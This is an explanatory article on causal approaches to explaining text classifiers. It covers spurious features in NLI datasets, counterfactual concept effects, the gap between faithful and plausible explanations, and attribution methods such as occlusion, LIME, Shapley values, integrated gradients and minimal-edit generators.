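# Causal methods for explaining text classifiers and detecting spurious features

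## What it means for part of a text to cause a prediction

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Examples include a spam filter and a large language model prompted to sort job applications into "qualified" and "unqualified". Much of the research on explaining text classifiers uses two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the classifier estimates how favourable a text is, for instance how many stars a restaurant reviewer would give. In natural language inference (NLI), it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral".

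A causal explanation of a prediction describes what the classifier would have returned if one thing in the text had been different and the rest had stayed the same. That thing may be a single word or a concept. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as the quality of service in a review, and it need not be expressed by any one word. Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that people want these explanations for different purposes. A physician may want the grounds for one patient's diagnosis, while a developer wants to know why a model keeps failing.

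Recording which words and concepts occur with which outputs is the easiest way to look for the cause of a prediction, but natural language inference (NLI) data show why it is not enough.

### Clues that crowd workers left in the data

For the two best-known NLI datasets, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and the broader MultiNLI, crowd workers were given a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true, and one definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that workers under time pressure fall back on habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The worker generalised to write the entailed hypothesis, which mentions "at least three people", added a purpose for the neutral one, in which she sells the sticks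 to provide for her family, and used negation for the contradiction, in which she is not taking money for them. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Both words were later found to be among the strongest signs of entailment in SNLI.

To measure how much the habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. A classifier that never receives the premise cannot be judging whether one sentence follows from another. The negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, and some phrases, such as "nobody is", occur only with that label, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations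 in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). In the MultiNLI training set that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments containing one of those four negation words. But none of the five most telling words for contradiction in MultiNLI appears in more than 7.6% of the contradictions, so the hypothesis-only classifier must be combining many small clues.

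Word overlap is a different kind of clue because it depends on the relation between the two sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every content word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, though in a different order. A model could get this pair right by assuming that a premise entails any sentence built from its own words. But the same assumption would wrongly predict that the premise entails "The actor was paid by the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the assumption and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle those 133 with a rule about negation and keep the overlap assumption.

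McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS, from thirty sentence templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer on pairs from half of the templates and the wrong answer on pairs from the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, a pretrained language model they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI, but on HANS all four models answered "entailment" nearly every time. On pairs where that answer was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). Crowd workers also found HANS hard, answering 76% correctly, but they did equally well on both halves, so overlap doesn't explain their errors.

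When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, the models generally did very well on HANS. This suggests that their earlier failures came more from the training data than from limits on what such models can represent. The improvement was uneven, though, and BERT fell to 0% on entailed passive sentences when the added examples included none of that type. These models are small by today's standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the design of the tests remains more relevant.

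### From a clue in the data to a cause of the output

The hypothesis-only result shows that the data contain a clue, but not whether a model that receives both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. That is likely, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because hypotheses with tell-tale wording may also be easier for a model that reasons correctly.

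A more direct test is to alter the text and rerun the model. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The phrase is always true, so it adds the word "not" without changing the correct label. Accuracy of the best of their six models fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, but most of this drop also occurred without negation. When they appended "and true is true" as a test of word overlap, the same model's accuracy fell to 47.2%, a loss of 27 points compared with 34.7 for the first phrase. The remaining 7.7 points can't be attributed to "not" alone, because the two phrases also differ in length and in the word "false".

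The experiment has both the strength and the weakness of causal work on text. The researchers changed the input and observed the output, so they didn't have to rely on correlations, but they changed more than the feature they wanted to study.

### Interventions, confounders and counterfactual texts

The terms used here come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. An intervention sets a variable C to a chosen value c, written do(C = c). This differs from observing cases where C happens to equal c, because those cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

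The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research centre that trains a classifier to find diagnoses in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. In the pooled records, the writing style of a hospital with many cases therefore correlates with the diagnosis, although the style doesn't cause the condition. The hospital is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. At a new hospital, the correlation disappears and the classifier's accuracy drops. Writing style is a mediator, a variable through which one variable (the hospital) affects another (the classifier's output).

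A causal graph records such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its causes and a noise term that stands for everything the graph leaves out. For a classifier f, in the simple version that Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, set up for images, the model has three steps:

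concepts = h(noise)

X = g(concepts, further noise)

output = f(X)

Here X is the input, g is whatever process turns concepts into an image or a text, and h is whatever process makes some concepts occur together. An intervention sets one concept to a constant instead of the value h gave it, then reruns the remaining steps.

A counterfactual does the same for one case, with all the noise terms held at the values they had. For a review, that means the same diner, on the same evening and with the same writing style, but with bad service. The counterfactual text is the text that would have resulted, which differs only in the changed concept and whatever that concept causes. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) distinguishes this textual counterfactual from the prediction counterfactual, which is the classifier's output for that text.

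In medicine or social science, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. Researchers therefore compare different patients, which requires assumptions, including ignorability and positivity. Ignorability means that, among patients who are alike on the recorded confounders, whether a patient took the drug is independent of how that patient would have fared with and without it. Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of taking the drug and some chance of not taking it. Randomised experiments satisfy both assumptions by design. Without randomisation, researchers have to argue for ignorability because they cannot test it from the data.

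The effect of a change is easier to measure on a classifier than on a patient, because anyone with access can run the classifier on both the original text and an edited one, and the first run doesn't affect the second. Feder and colleagues observe that the causal system under study is the predictor itself, and Goyal and colleagues make the related point that a fixed classifier's output depends on concepts only through the input. Given both texts, the effect of the edit is the difference between the two outputs, and no hidden variable can confound it.

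Turning a change in a concept into a change in the text is difficult. Goyal and colleagues have to assume that one can change a single concept without changing the others, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude one another. In language it also fails in subtler ways. Feder and colleagues ask the reader to imagine turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant. Even a small edit can be ambiguous. When someone rewrites an American text in British English, "colors" becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the place of writing affects only the spelling or also the subject matter. An annotator who rewrites an NLI example without negation may also use another stock phrase, which replaces the old clue with a new one. Human-written counterfactuals are therefore, as Toker and colleagues put it, an imperfect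 proxy for true counterfactuals.

### The average effect and the effect on one text

Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as the average change in the output when an intervention moves a concept from one value to another. For a change from c to c′:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

E is the average over all texts the process could produce. The CaCE is what statisticians call the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. Since a classifier returns one probability per label, the CaCE is a list with one number per label.

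The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, concerns one text x. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a collection of restaurant reviews with edited versions, defined it in terms of the state of affairs u behind the review, meaning this diner's visit to this restaurant:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

The first term remains an average because the same visit could have led to many wordings. In practice, researchers have one or a few edited texts x′ and use f(x′) − f(x) as the estimate. Toker and colleagues avoid this approximation in their artificial datasets, where a language model writes every text and always gives the same wording for the same inputs.

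A concept can have a CaCE of zero, meaning no effect on average, and still change the prediction for every text. If adding a joke raises the predicted rating by 0.3 in half of all reviews and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the CaCE of jokes is zero. Showing that a classifier ignores a concept therefore requires measuring its effect on individual texts.

### Food, service and a misleading correlation

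An invented example shows why the do-notation is useful. Suppose a classifier returns a 0.8 probability of "positive" when a restaurant review praises the service and 0.2 when it criticises the service. What the review says about the food doesn't affect the probability. But the available reviews come from real restaurants, where good food and good service tend to occur together. Of 100 reviews that praise the food, 90 also praise the service, compared with 10 of 100 that criticise the food.

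| Reviews | Service praised (output 0.8) | Service criticised (output 0.2) | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that praise the food | 90 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 100 that criticise the food | 10 | 90 | 0.26 |

The mean for the first row is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for the second 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the naive difference is 0.48. But editing only the remarks about food in any of these 200 reviews does not change the output, so the effect of food alone is 0. The 0.48 is entirely the effect of service, 0.6, multiplied by the gap in how often the two groups praise the service, 0.8. An analyst who relied on the naive difference would wrongly report that food matters a great deal.

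Comparing reviews that give the same opinion of the service recovers the right answer without any editing. Among reviews that praise the service, the mean output is 0.8 whether they praise or criticise the food. Among those that criticise the service, it is 0.2 in both cases. The difference is 0 within each level of service, so it is 0 whatever weights the levels get. Half of the 200 reviews praise the service, so the levels get equal weight, and the estimated mean output is 0.5 under both do(food = good) and do(food = bad).

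This comparison works because two conditions hold that often fail in practice. First, the analyst knew to hold service fixed and had a record of it for every review. If the classifier had responded to an unrecorded property correlated with good food, the comparison would still have shown a false effect. Second, every cell of the table contains some reviews. If all 100 reviews with good food had praised the service, and none of the others had, the analyst could not have compared reviews with and without good food at either level of service. The analyst could fix this failure of positivity by writing the missing texts and running the classifier on them.

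Goyal and colleagues produced the same situation with a trained network. They generated images of a single bar, horizontal or vertical, in red or green, and trained the network to report the orientation. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Because they generated the images, they could change only a bar's colour. Doing so did not change the network's answer, so the CaCE of colour was zero. But TCAV, an explanation method that finds a concept's direction inside the network and tests whether the output responds along it, gave colour a score of 1.0. It had given 0 on data where colour and orientation were balanced. Colour had no effect on the network's answer in either case, so the correlation in the data probably caused the difference.

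### Total and direct effects

The food example depends on an unstated assumption that food does not cause service. Suppose instead that bad food makes the service worse, because the waiters spend the evening handling complaints, and that this accounts for the whole correlation between the two. Service is then a mediator, so an intervention that improves the food also improves the service in most reviews, and the classifier's mean output rises from 0.26 to 0.74. The effect of better food on the output is 0.48 when all routes are counted, but still zero through the route that bypasses service. The table of reviews is the same in both cases, so only the causal graph distinguishes them.

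Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the general definitions. The total effect is what follows when one sets the cause and lets everything downstream respond. A direct effect leaves out the influence that passes through mediators, and there are two ways of doing that. Write Y(x, z) for the outcome when the cause has value x and the mediator value z. The controlled direct effect of moving from x* to x fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everybody:

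controlled direct effect = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x*, z)]

The natural direct effect leaves each case with the mediator value Z(x*) that it had before the change:

natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

Editing the remarks about food and leaving the remarks about service unchanged gives the natural direct effect, since every review keeps the service it had. This can differ from the controlled direct effect, which fixes service at one value, when the concepts interact. If a classifier responds to food only in reviews that praise the service, then for a review that complains about both, the natural direct effect of better food is zero, but the controlled direct effect with service fixed at "good" is not. Pearl gives the example of a drug that works only together with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug.

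The choice between direct and total effects matters most in discrimination law. Pearl notes that an employer in a discrimination dispute must show that sex or race did not directly influence the decision, even if it had an influence through qualifications. For a classifier that screens CVs, changing the applicant's name and pronouns roughly measures the direct effect of gender. Measuring the total effect would require rewriting the CV to show the schooling and career the applicant would have had if their gender were different. Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to intervene on an attribute like race at all. Feder and colleagues mention a proposal to use observable proxies, such as names, instead.

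*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives instructions for writing counterfactual texts. The writer holds the confounders fixed, and either lets the mediators change to measure the total effect or holds them fixed too to measure the direct effect. The writer never holds fixed a variable that both the concept and the outcome influence, since doing so creates a correlation where there was none.

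CaCE can refer to either a direct or a total effect. Goyal and colleagues hold all other concepts fixed, which gives a direct effect wherever one concept causes another. Toker and colleagues let the change propagate through the whole causal graph before a language model writes the new text, so they measure total effects. Both approaches are legitimate, but readers comparing their results should know that they measure different effects.

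### What matters for the label, for the output and inside the model

Three questions about a concept are easy to confuse: whether it affects the true label, whether it affects the model's output, and whether the model merely encodes it, meaning that the concept could be recovered from the model's internal state.

Abraham and colleagues report figures for both the true label and the model's output. They had crowd workers edit restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit, and five other people rated each text from one to five stars. The average change in those ratings is the effect on the label. They also ran the texts through a BERT model fine-tuned to predict the stars.

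| Aspect edited from negative to positive | Change in people's rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, and both have the same ranking. But service affects BERT's predictions almost 50% more than it affects diners' ratings, and ambiance affects them over a third more. These gaps are much larger than the variation between five training runs, which was at most 0.04 stars. Using BERT's predictions to estimate what diners care about would therefore overstate the importance of service, and using diners' ratings to estimate what BERT responds to would understate it.

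The same distinction applies to negation in the NLI data. Negation often does affect the true label, because inserting "not" into an entailed hypothesis usually turns it into a contradiction. The mere presence of a negation word, regardless of what it negates, has no bearing on the label, and Naik and colleagues isolate that part with their harmless tail. Gururangan and colleagues likewise warn against simply deleting the easy examples, because a model should also learn true relations, such as that a dog is an animal.

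Probing addresses the third question, about encoding. A researcher freezes a trained model, takes its internal representations of many sentences, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the property, but it does not necessarily use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models on a part of MultiNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the models tell the labels apart. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the models started. In a related comparison on the full data, starting with random vectors instead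 reduced the probe's accuracy for that architecture from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Those networks were fairly simple, but Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They found that how well a probe can recover a property does not correlate with how much the property matters for the task. They measured how much it matters by removing the property from the representation and observing performance, which is again an intervention. Gat and colleagues treat it as a plain error to infer that a model uses a property because it encodes that property, and on this evidence they are right.

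### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. In the restaurant example, most readers would accept "the review praises the food" as the reason for a positive prediction because it agrees with what they know about restaurants, but it is false for that classifier.

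Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons, a plausible but unfaithful one may be worse than any alternative. They also show that unfaithful explanations can be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

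Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the reasons human annotators give for the correct label does not measure faithfulness either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong. The claim that a model is interpretable by design also needs to be tested.

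Causal effects let us test an explanation without relying on anyone's opinion of it. If an explanation ranks food above service, one can edit each in the text and see which edit changes the output more. Gat and colleagues use the term "order-faithfulness" for the requirement that such rankings be correct. Somebody still has to judge whether an edit changed the food and nothing else, but that is a judgement about a text, and people are fairly good at those. CaCE cannot distinguish between two models that return the same output for every possible text, because they have the same CaCE for every concept even if they compute the output in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that equal predictions mean equal reasoning, and they leave open whether this assumption is sound.

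They doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever exist. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

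## Attributing a prediction to words by changing them

The most direct way to measure what a word contributes to a prediction is to remove it and run the classifier again. This procedure, called occlusion, needs no access to the model's internals. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as masking or replacing a token, or a short run of tokens, and measuring the change in a chosen output. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, usually words or pieces of words.

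### One review in eight versions

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "Delicious food, superb wine, slow service" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An analyst deletes the three adjectives in every combination and gets these results:

| Words deleted | Probability of "positive" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| delicious | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| superb | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| slow | 0.96 | +0.06 |
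| delicious, superb | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| delicious, slow | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| superb, slow | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| All three | 0.50 | −0.40 |

Among single deletions, removing "slow" changes the output most, and removing either word of praise hardly changes it. But deleting both words of praise lowers the output by 0.70 and changes the label to negative. The two words are redundant, because either is enough to keep the prediction positive. The change of 0.02 from deleting only "delicious" is therefore a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on that word.

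Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing their texts. For its deletion test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses only sentences with exactly one sentiment word, because a second one would still convey the sentiment. Few real reviews contain only one sentiment word, and redundancy probably grows with length. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, had GPT-4o name the three words that mattered most to its classification, then masked them and had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. The classification changed for 93% of Amazon review sentences, which averaged 11 words, but for only 44% of film reviews, which averaged 213. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the words left in place, which can outweigh the new ones. GPT-4o may also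 have been worse at picking the right three words from a long review.

Replacing a word measures something different from deleting it. Changing "delicious" to "bland" might lower the output to 0.55, while changing it to "tasty" might not move the output. Deleting "delicious" compares praise of the food with no opinion of it, whereas changing it to "bland" compares praise with criticism. Neither comparison is correct in general, so a word's score is hard to interpret without knowing what, if anything, replaced the word.

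### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Testing words in many combinations, as in the table, reveals the redundancy. Two popular methods do this and summarize the results as one score per word.

LIME makes many copies of a text, each with a random subset of its words masked or deleted, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output by adding up one weight for every word present, with copies closer to the original counting for more in the fit. These weights are the explanation. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used between 100 and 3,000 copies per text. If all eight versions of the restaurant review counted equally, the weights would be 0.29 for "delicious", 0.29 for "superb" and −0.12 for "slow", with a constant of 0.545. But a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either "delicious"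 or "superb" is enough on its own. For the version that keeps only "slow", the linear model predicts 0.425, while the classifier returned 0.20.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. One adds the words to an empty text in every possible order, notes how much the output changes as each word enters, and averages over the orders:

score of word i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

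The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, n is the number of words in the text, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. In the example, the three adjectives can enter in six orders. "Delicious" enters first in two of them and adds 0.44 each time. It enters second after "superb" once, adding 0.02, and second after "slow" once, adding 0.68. In the other two orders it enters last and adds 0.02 each time. Its score is the average over the six orders, 0.27. "Superb" also gets 0.27 and "slow" gets −0.14, and the three scores add up to 0.40, the difference between the full review and the review without adjectives.

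A text of 20 words has over a million such versions. SHAP, the usual software for computing these values, approximates them because the exact calculation requires a combinatorial amount of computation (*Jacobian Scopes*, 2026). Even so, Tan and colleagues estimate that LIME or SHAP needs 100 to 1,000 model calls for each classification, which they consider impractical for large language models.

Each run of the classifier in LIME or SHAP is an intervention on the input, but the scores are averages over many interventions, most of them on versions of the review that nobody would write. Shapley values divide credit among the words and don't predict the effect of an edit. Each word of praise has a Shapley value of 0.27, yet no deletion in the table changes the output by that amount. A classifier that simply added 0.27 for each word of praise and subtracted 0.14 for "slow" would have the same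 Shapley values, but deleting "delicious" would lower its output by 0.27 instead of 0.02.

Integrated gradients depart further from changes that a writer could make. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient shows how steeply the output rises or falls as those numbers change very slightly. Where words are redundant, the output may be almost flat around the actual text, so the gradient is close to zero for words that matter. The method therefore starts from a baseline b that stands for missing information, such as all zeros or the embedding of the mask token, and moves in m small steps to the actual embeddings x:

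score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average over k = 1, …, m of the gradient at b + (k/m)(x − b)

With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. But the intermediate points are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text. A simpler method, gradient times input, skips the path and multiplies the gradient at the actual text by the embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that such local sensitivity does not match the size of the change a person has in mind. Someone who asks about the effect of "delicious" is thinking of removing the whole word.

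Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) gave an early causal description of this kind of work in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. They studied models that turn one text into another, as in translation. A text classifier would be the special case with a one-word output. Their method feeds the model many altered versions of an input and infers from the responses which output tokens depend on which input tokens. It records these dependencies as a graph, divides the graph into groups of connected tokens and returns the most relevant groups. They describe the tokens in a group as causally related because the method finds the links by changing the input.

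Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generated the altered inputs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and can turn slightly different numbers into a similar sentence. They did this instead of deleting words at random so that the inputs would stay meaningful. But a small shift in the numbers can change several words together, and when two words always change together, it is impossible to separate their effects on the model being explained.

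### Inputs unlike the training data

"Food, superb wine, slow service" is still a passable review, but many of the versions that LIME and SHAP use lack half their words or more. Most classifiers were not trained on such texts. The usual objection is that their confidence may drop because the input is strange, not because a particular word is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. For one trained model, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. They worry that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, when the model's response to an unfamiliar kind of input depends partly on its random starting weights and its designer's settings. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify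 single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which the model learned nothing about from its training data, yet every explanation compares the prediction with the model's output for that token.

Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing words. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on SNLI and on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Since every method removed the same tokens, differences in accuracy reflect the method of removal. Replacing tokens with the mask token and hiding them from the model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, worked best. Setting embeddings to zero left BERT's accuracy on SST-2 up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token did. Filling the gaps with likely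 words and averaging the predictions was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. Part of that loss may have a different cause, because a likely word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Their remedy is to train the classifier on such inputs too. During training they added a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On texts with words removed, it rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method almost stopped mattering.

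The training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. A common measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in a model's confidence after removing the words an explanation marks as important. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the best word sets found by random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models but by 31.6 in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal sharply lowers the model's confidence. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because their training also teaches a model to predict from whatever words remain.

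They also found that LIME often did worse than trying random sets of words when both methods were allowed the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. Random search won nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency, which measures how well the model's confidence holds up when only the marked words are kept. The search had an advantage because it optimised the score directly, but LIME's losses of up to 21.5 points are still large.

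People who build their own classifier can retrain it. But this does not explain a classifier already in use, because the retrained model is a different one, and customers of a commercial language model usually cannot retrain it this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* nevertheless defines faithfulness so that masking is a valid intervention only if the model saw masked text in training. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that changing words can make a text incoherent and unlike the training data, but *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) still scores attributions by setting the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero.

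The objection is weak when a method deletes one adjective from a fluent sentence. It is more serious for Shapley values, which give the nearly empty versions of a text as much weight as the nearly complete ones.

### Minimal edits that change the label

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the text natural by looking for a minimal edit, the smallest change to a text that makes the classifier change its label, instead of removing words. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses such edits to explain why a model gave one answer rather than a particular other one. In one reading-comprehension example, the model is asked how Ann will travel to Linda's home and answers "by train". Replacing a meeting at the train station with one at Ann's home changes the answer to "on foot". Changing it to "by car" would take a different edit.

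MiCE first trains a T5 language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. It makes the gaps by masking the 20% to 55% of tokens where the classifier's gradient is largest. The editor then receives the text to be explained, again with gaps, and the new label. MiCE uses a binary search between 0% and 55% to look for the smallest share of masked tokens that still changes the prediction. At each of four levels of the search, the editor writes 15 versions, and the three that bring the classifier closest to the new label go into the next round. The search ends at the first success or after three rounds.

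On film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), MiCE changed the label every time and altered about 17% of the words. It succeeded on 99% of newsgroup texts by altering about 26% of the words, and on 92% to 95% of reading-comprehension questions by altering about a third. Placing the gaps at random in the first stage, instead of using the gradient, raised the average edit on film reviews from 17% to 26% of the words, so the gradient helped locate the words to which the classifier was sensitive. The search takes about 15 seconds per film review.

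In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built a general rewriting tool that does not depend on any classifier. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of sentences in which the second is an altered version of the first. The user chooses the kind of change with a control code. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle. The user can also mark where the change should go with a blank. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice to produce eight rewrites in which the tool chose where to make the change and eight in which blanks replaced the words for a sensitive attribute.

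Polyjuice generates rewrites without using the classifier, so its output doesn't yet explain any model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how to get an explanation by running the classifier on all the rewrites and keeping those that change its prediction most. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice needs training pairs that don't exist for every classification task.

Large language models have made such special training less necessary. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, in which a language model edits a text to change the classifier's prediction to a chosen label. The classifier then labels the edited text. If the label has not changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again, stopping at the first success. Confidence feedback is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted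 label. Attribution feedback lists the words that SHAP, LIME or a similar method scores highest. Natural-language feedback is the language model's critique of its own edit.

Wang and colleagues used three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit the texts and BERT to classify them. Compared with three earlier methods, iFlip raised validity, the share of edits that change the label, by an average of 78.8% in relative terms, while the edits' similarity to the original fell by a relative 4.95%. With the smallest language model on news topics, for example, the best earlier method changed the label for 51.0% of texts, and iFlip did so for 73.0% to 80.2%, depending on the feedback. But with the 32-billion-parameter model on SNLI premises, five of iFlip's seven variants did slightly worse than the best earlier method.

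Most of the improvement seems to come from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success. Without feedback, the smallest writer succeeded on 74.2% of the news texts. On SNLI premises, its success rate was 50.8% without feedback, 55.8% to 62.4% when the feedback listed the most important words, and 67.2% when it listed random words. The attribution scores therefore can't have guided these edits well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the writers don't limit their changes to the listed words and often rephrase whole sentences.

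The rephrasing also makes it doubtful that these edits are minimal. Ross and colleagues counted changed words, while Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between embeddings of the original and edited texts, where 1 means no difference. iFlip scored 0.80 to 0.90 on film reviews but only 0.46 to 0.54 on news topics. The highest success rate on news, 97.5%, came with a similarity of about 0.46. Simply prompting the 32-billion-parameter model for a small edit gave a similarity of 0.86 but changed the label only 16.4% of the time. Three people who rated edits of ten news texts were much more satisfied with iFlip's than with those of two earlier methods, but satisfaction is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

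### What a changed label proves

An edit that changes the label shows that the edit was sufficient to change this classifier's prediction on this text, but not how much each edited word contributed. Deleting "delicious" and "superb" turns the restaurant review negative, but the classifier may have responded only to "delicious". To check, an analyst has to restore one word at a time. Ross and colleagues concede that their edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the label.

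Different edits to the same text can each be enough to change a classifier's prediction. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews where the human edit had also changed the prediction. The edits were similar in size (15% of the words for people, 18% for MiCE), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. So most of these reviews had at least two quite different edits that produced the other label, and an explanation that shows only one may mislead readers about what the prediction depends on.

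A change in the label is also a poor measure of an effect's size. A drop in predicted probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label, even though it is much smaller than a drop from 0.95 to 0.55, which doesn't. Estimating the average effect of a concept such as service requires rewriting the concept across many texts and comparing the probabilities.

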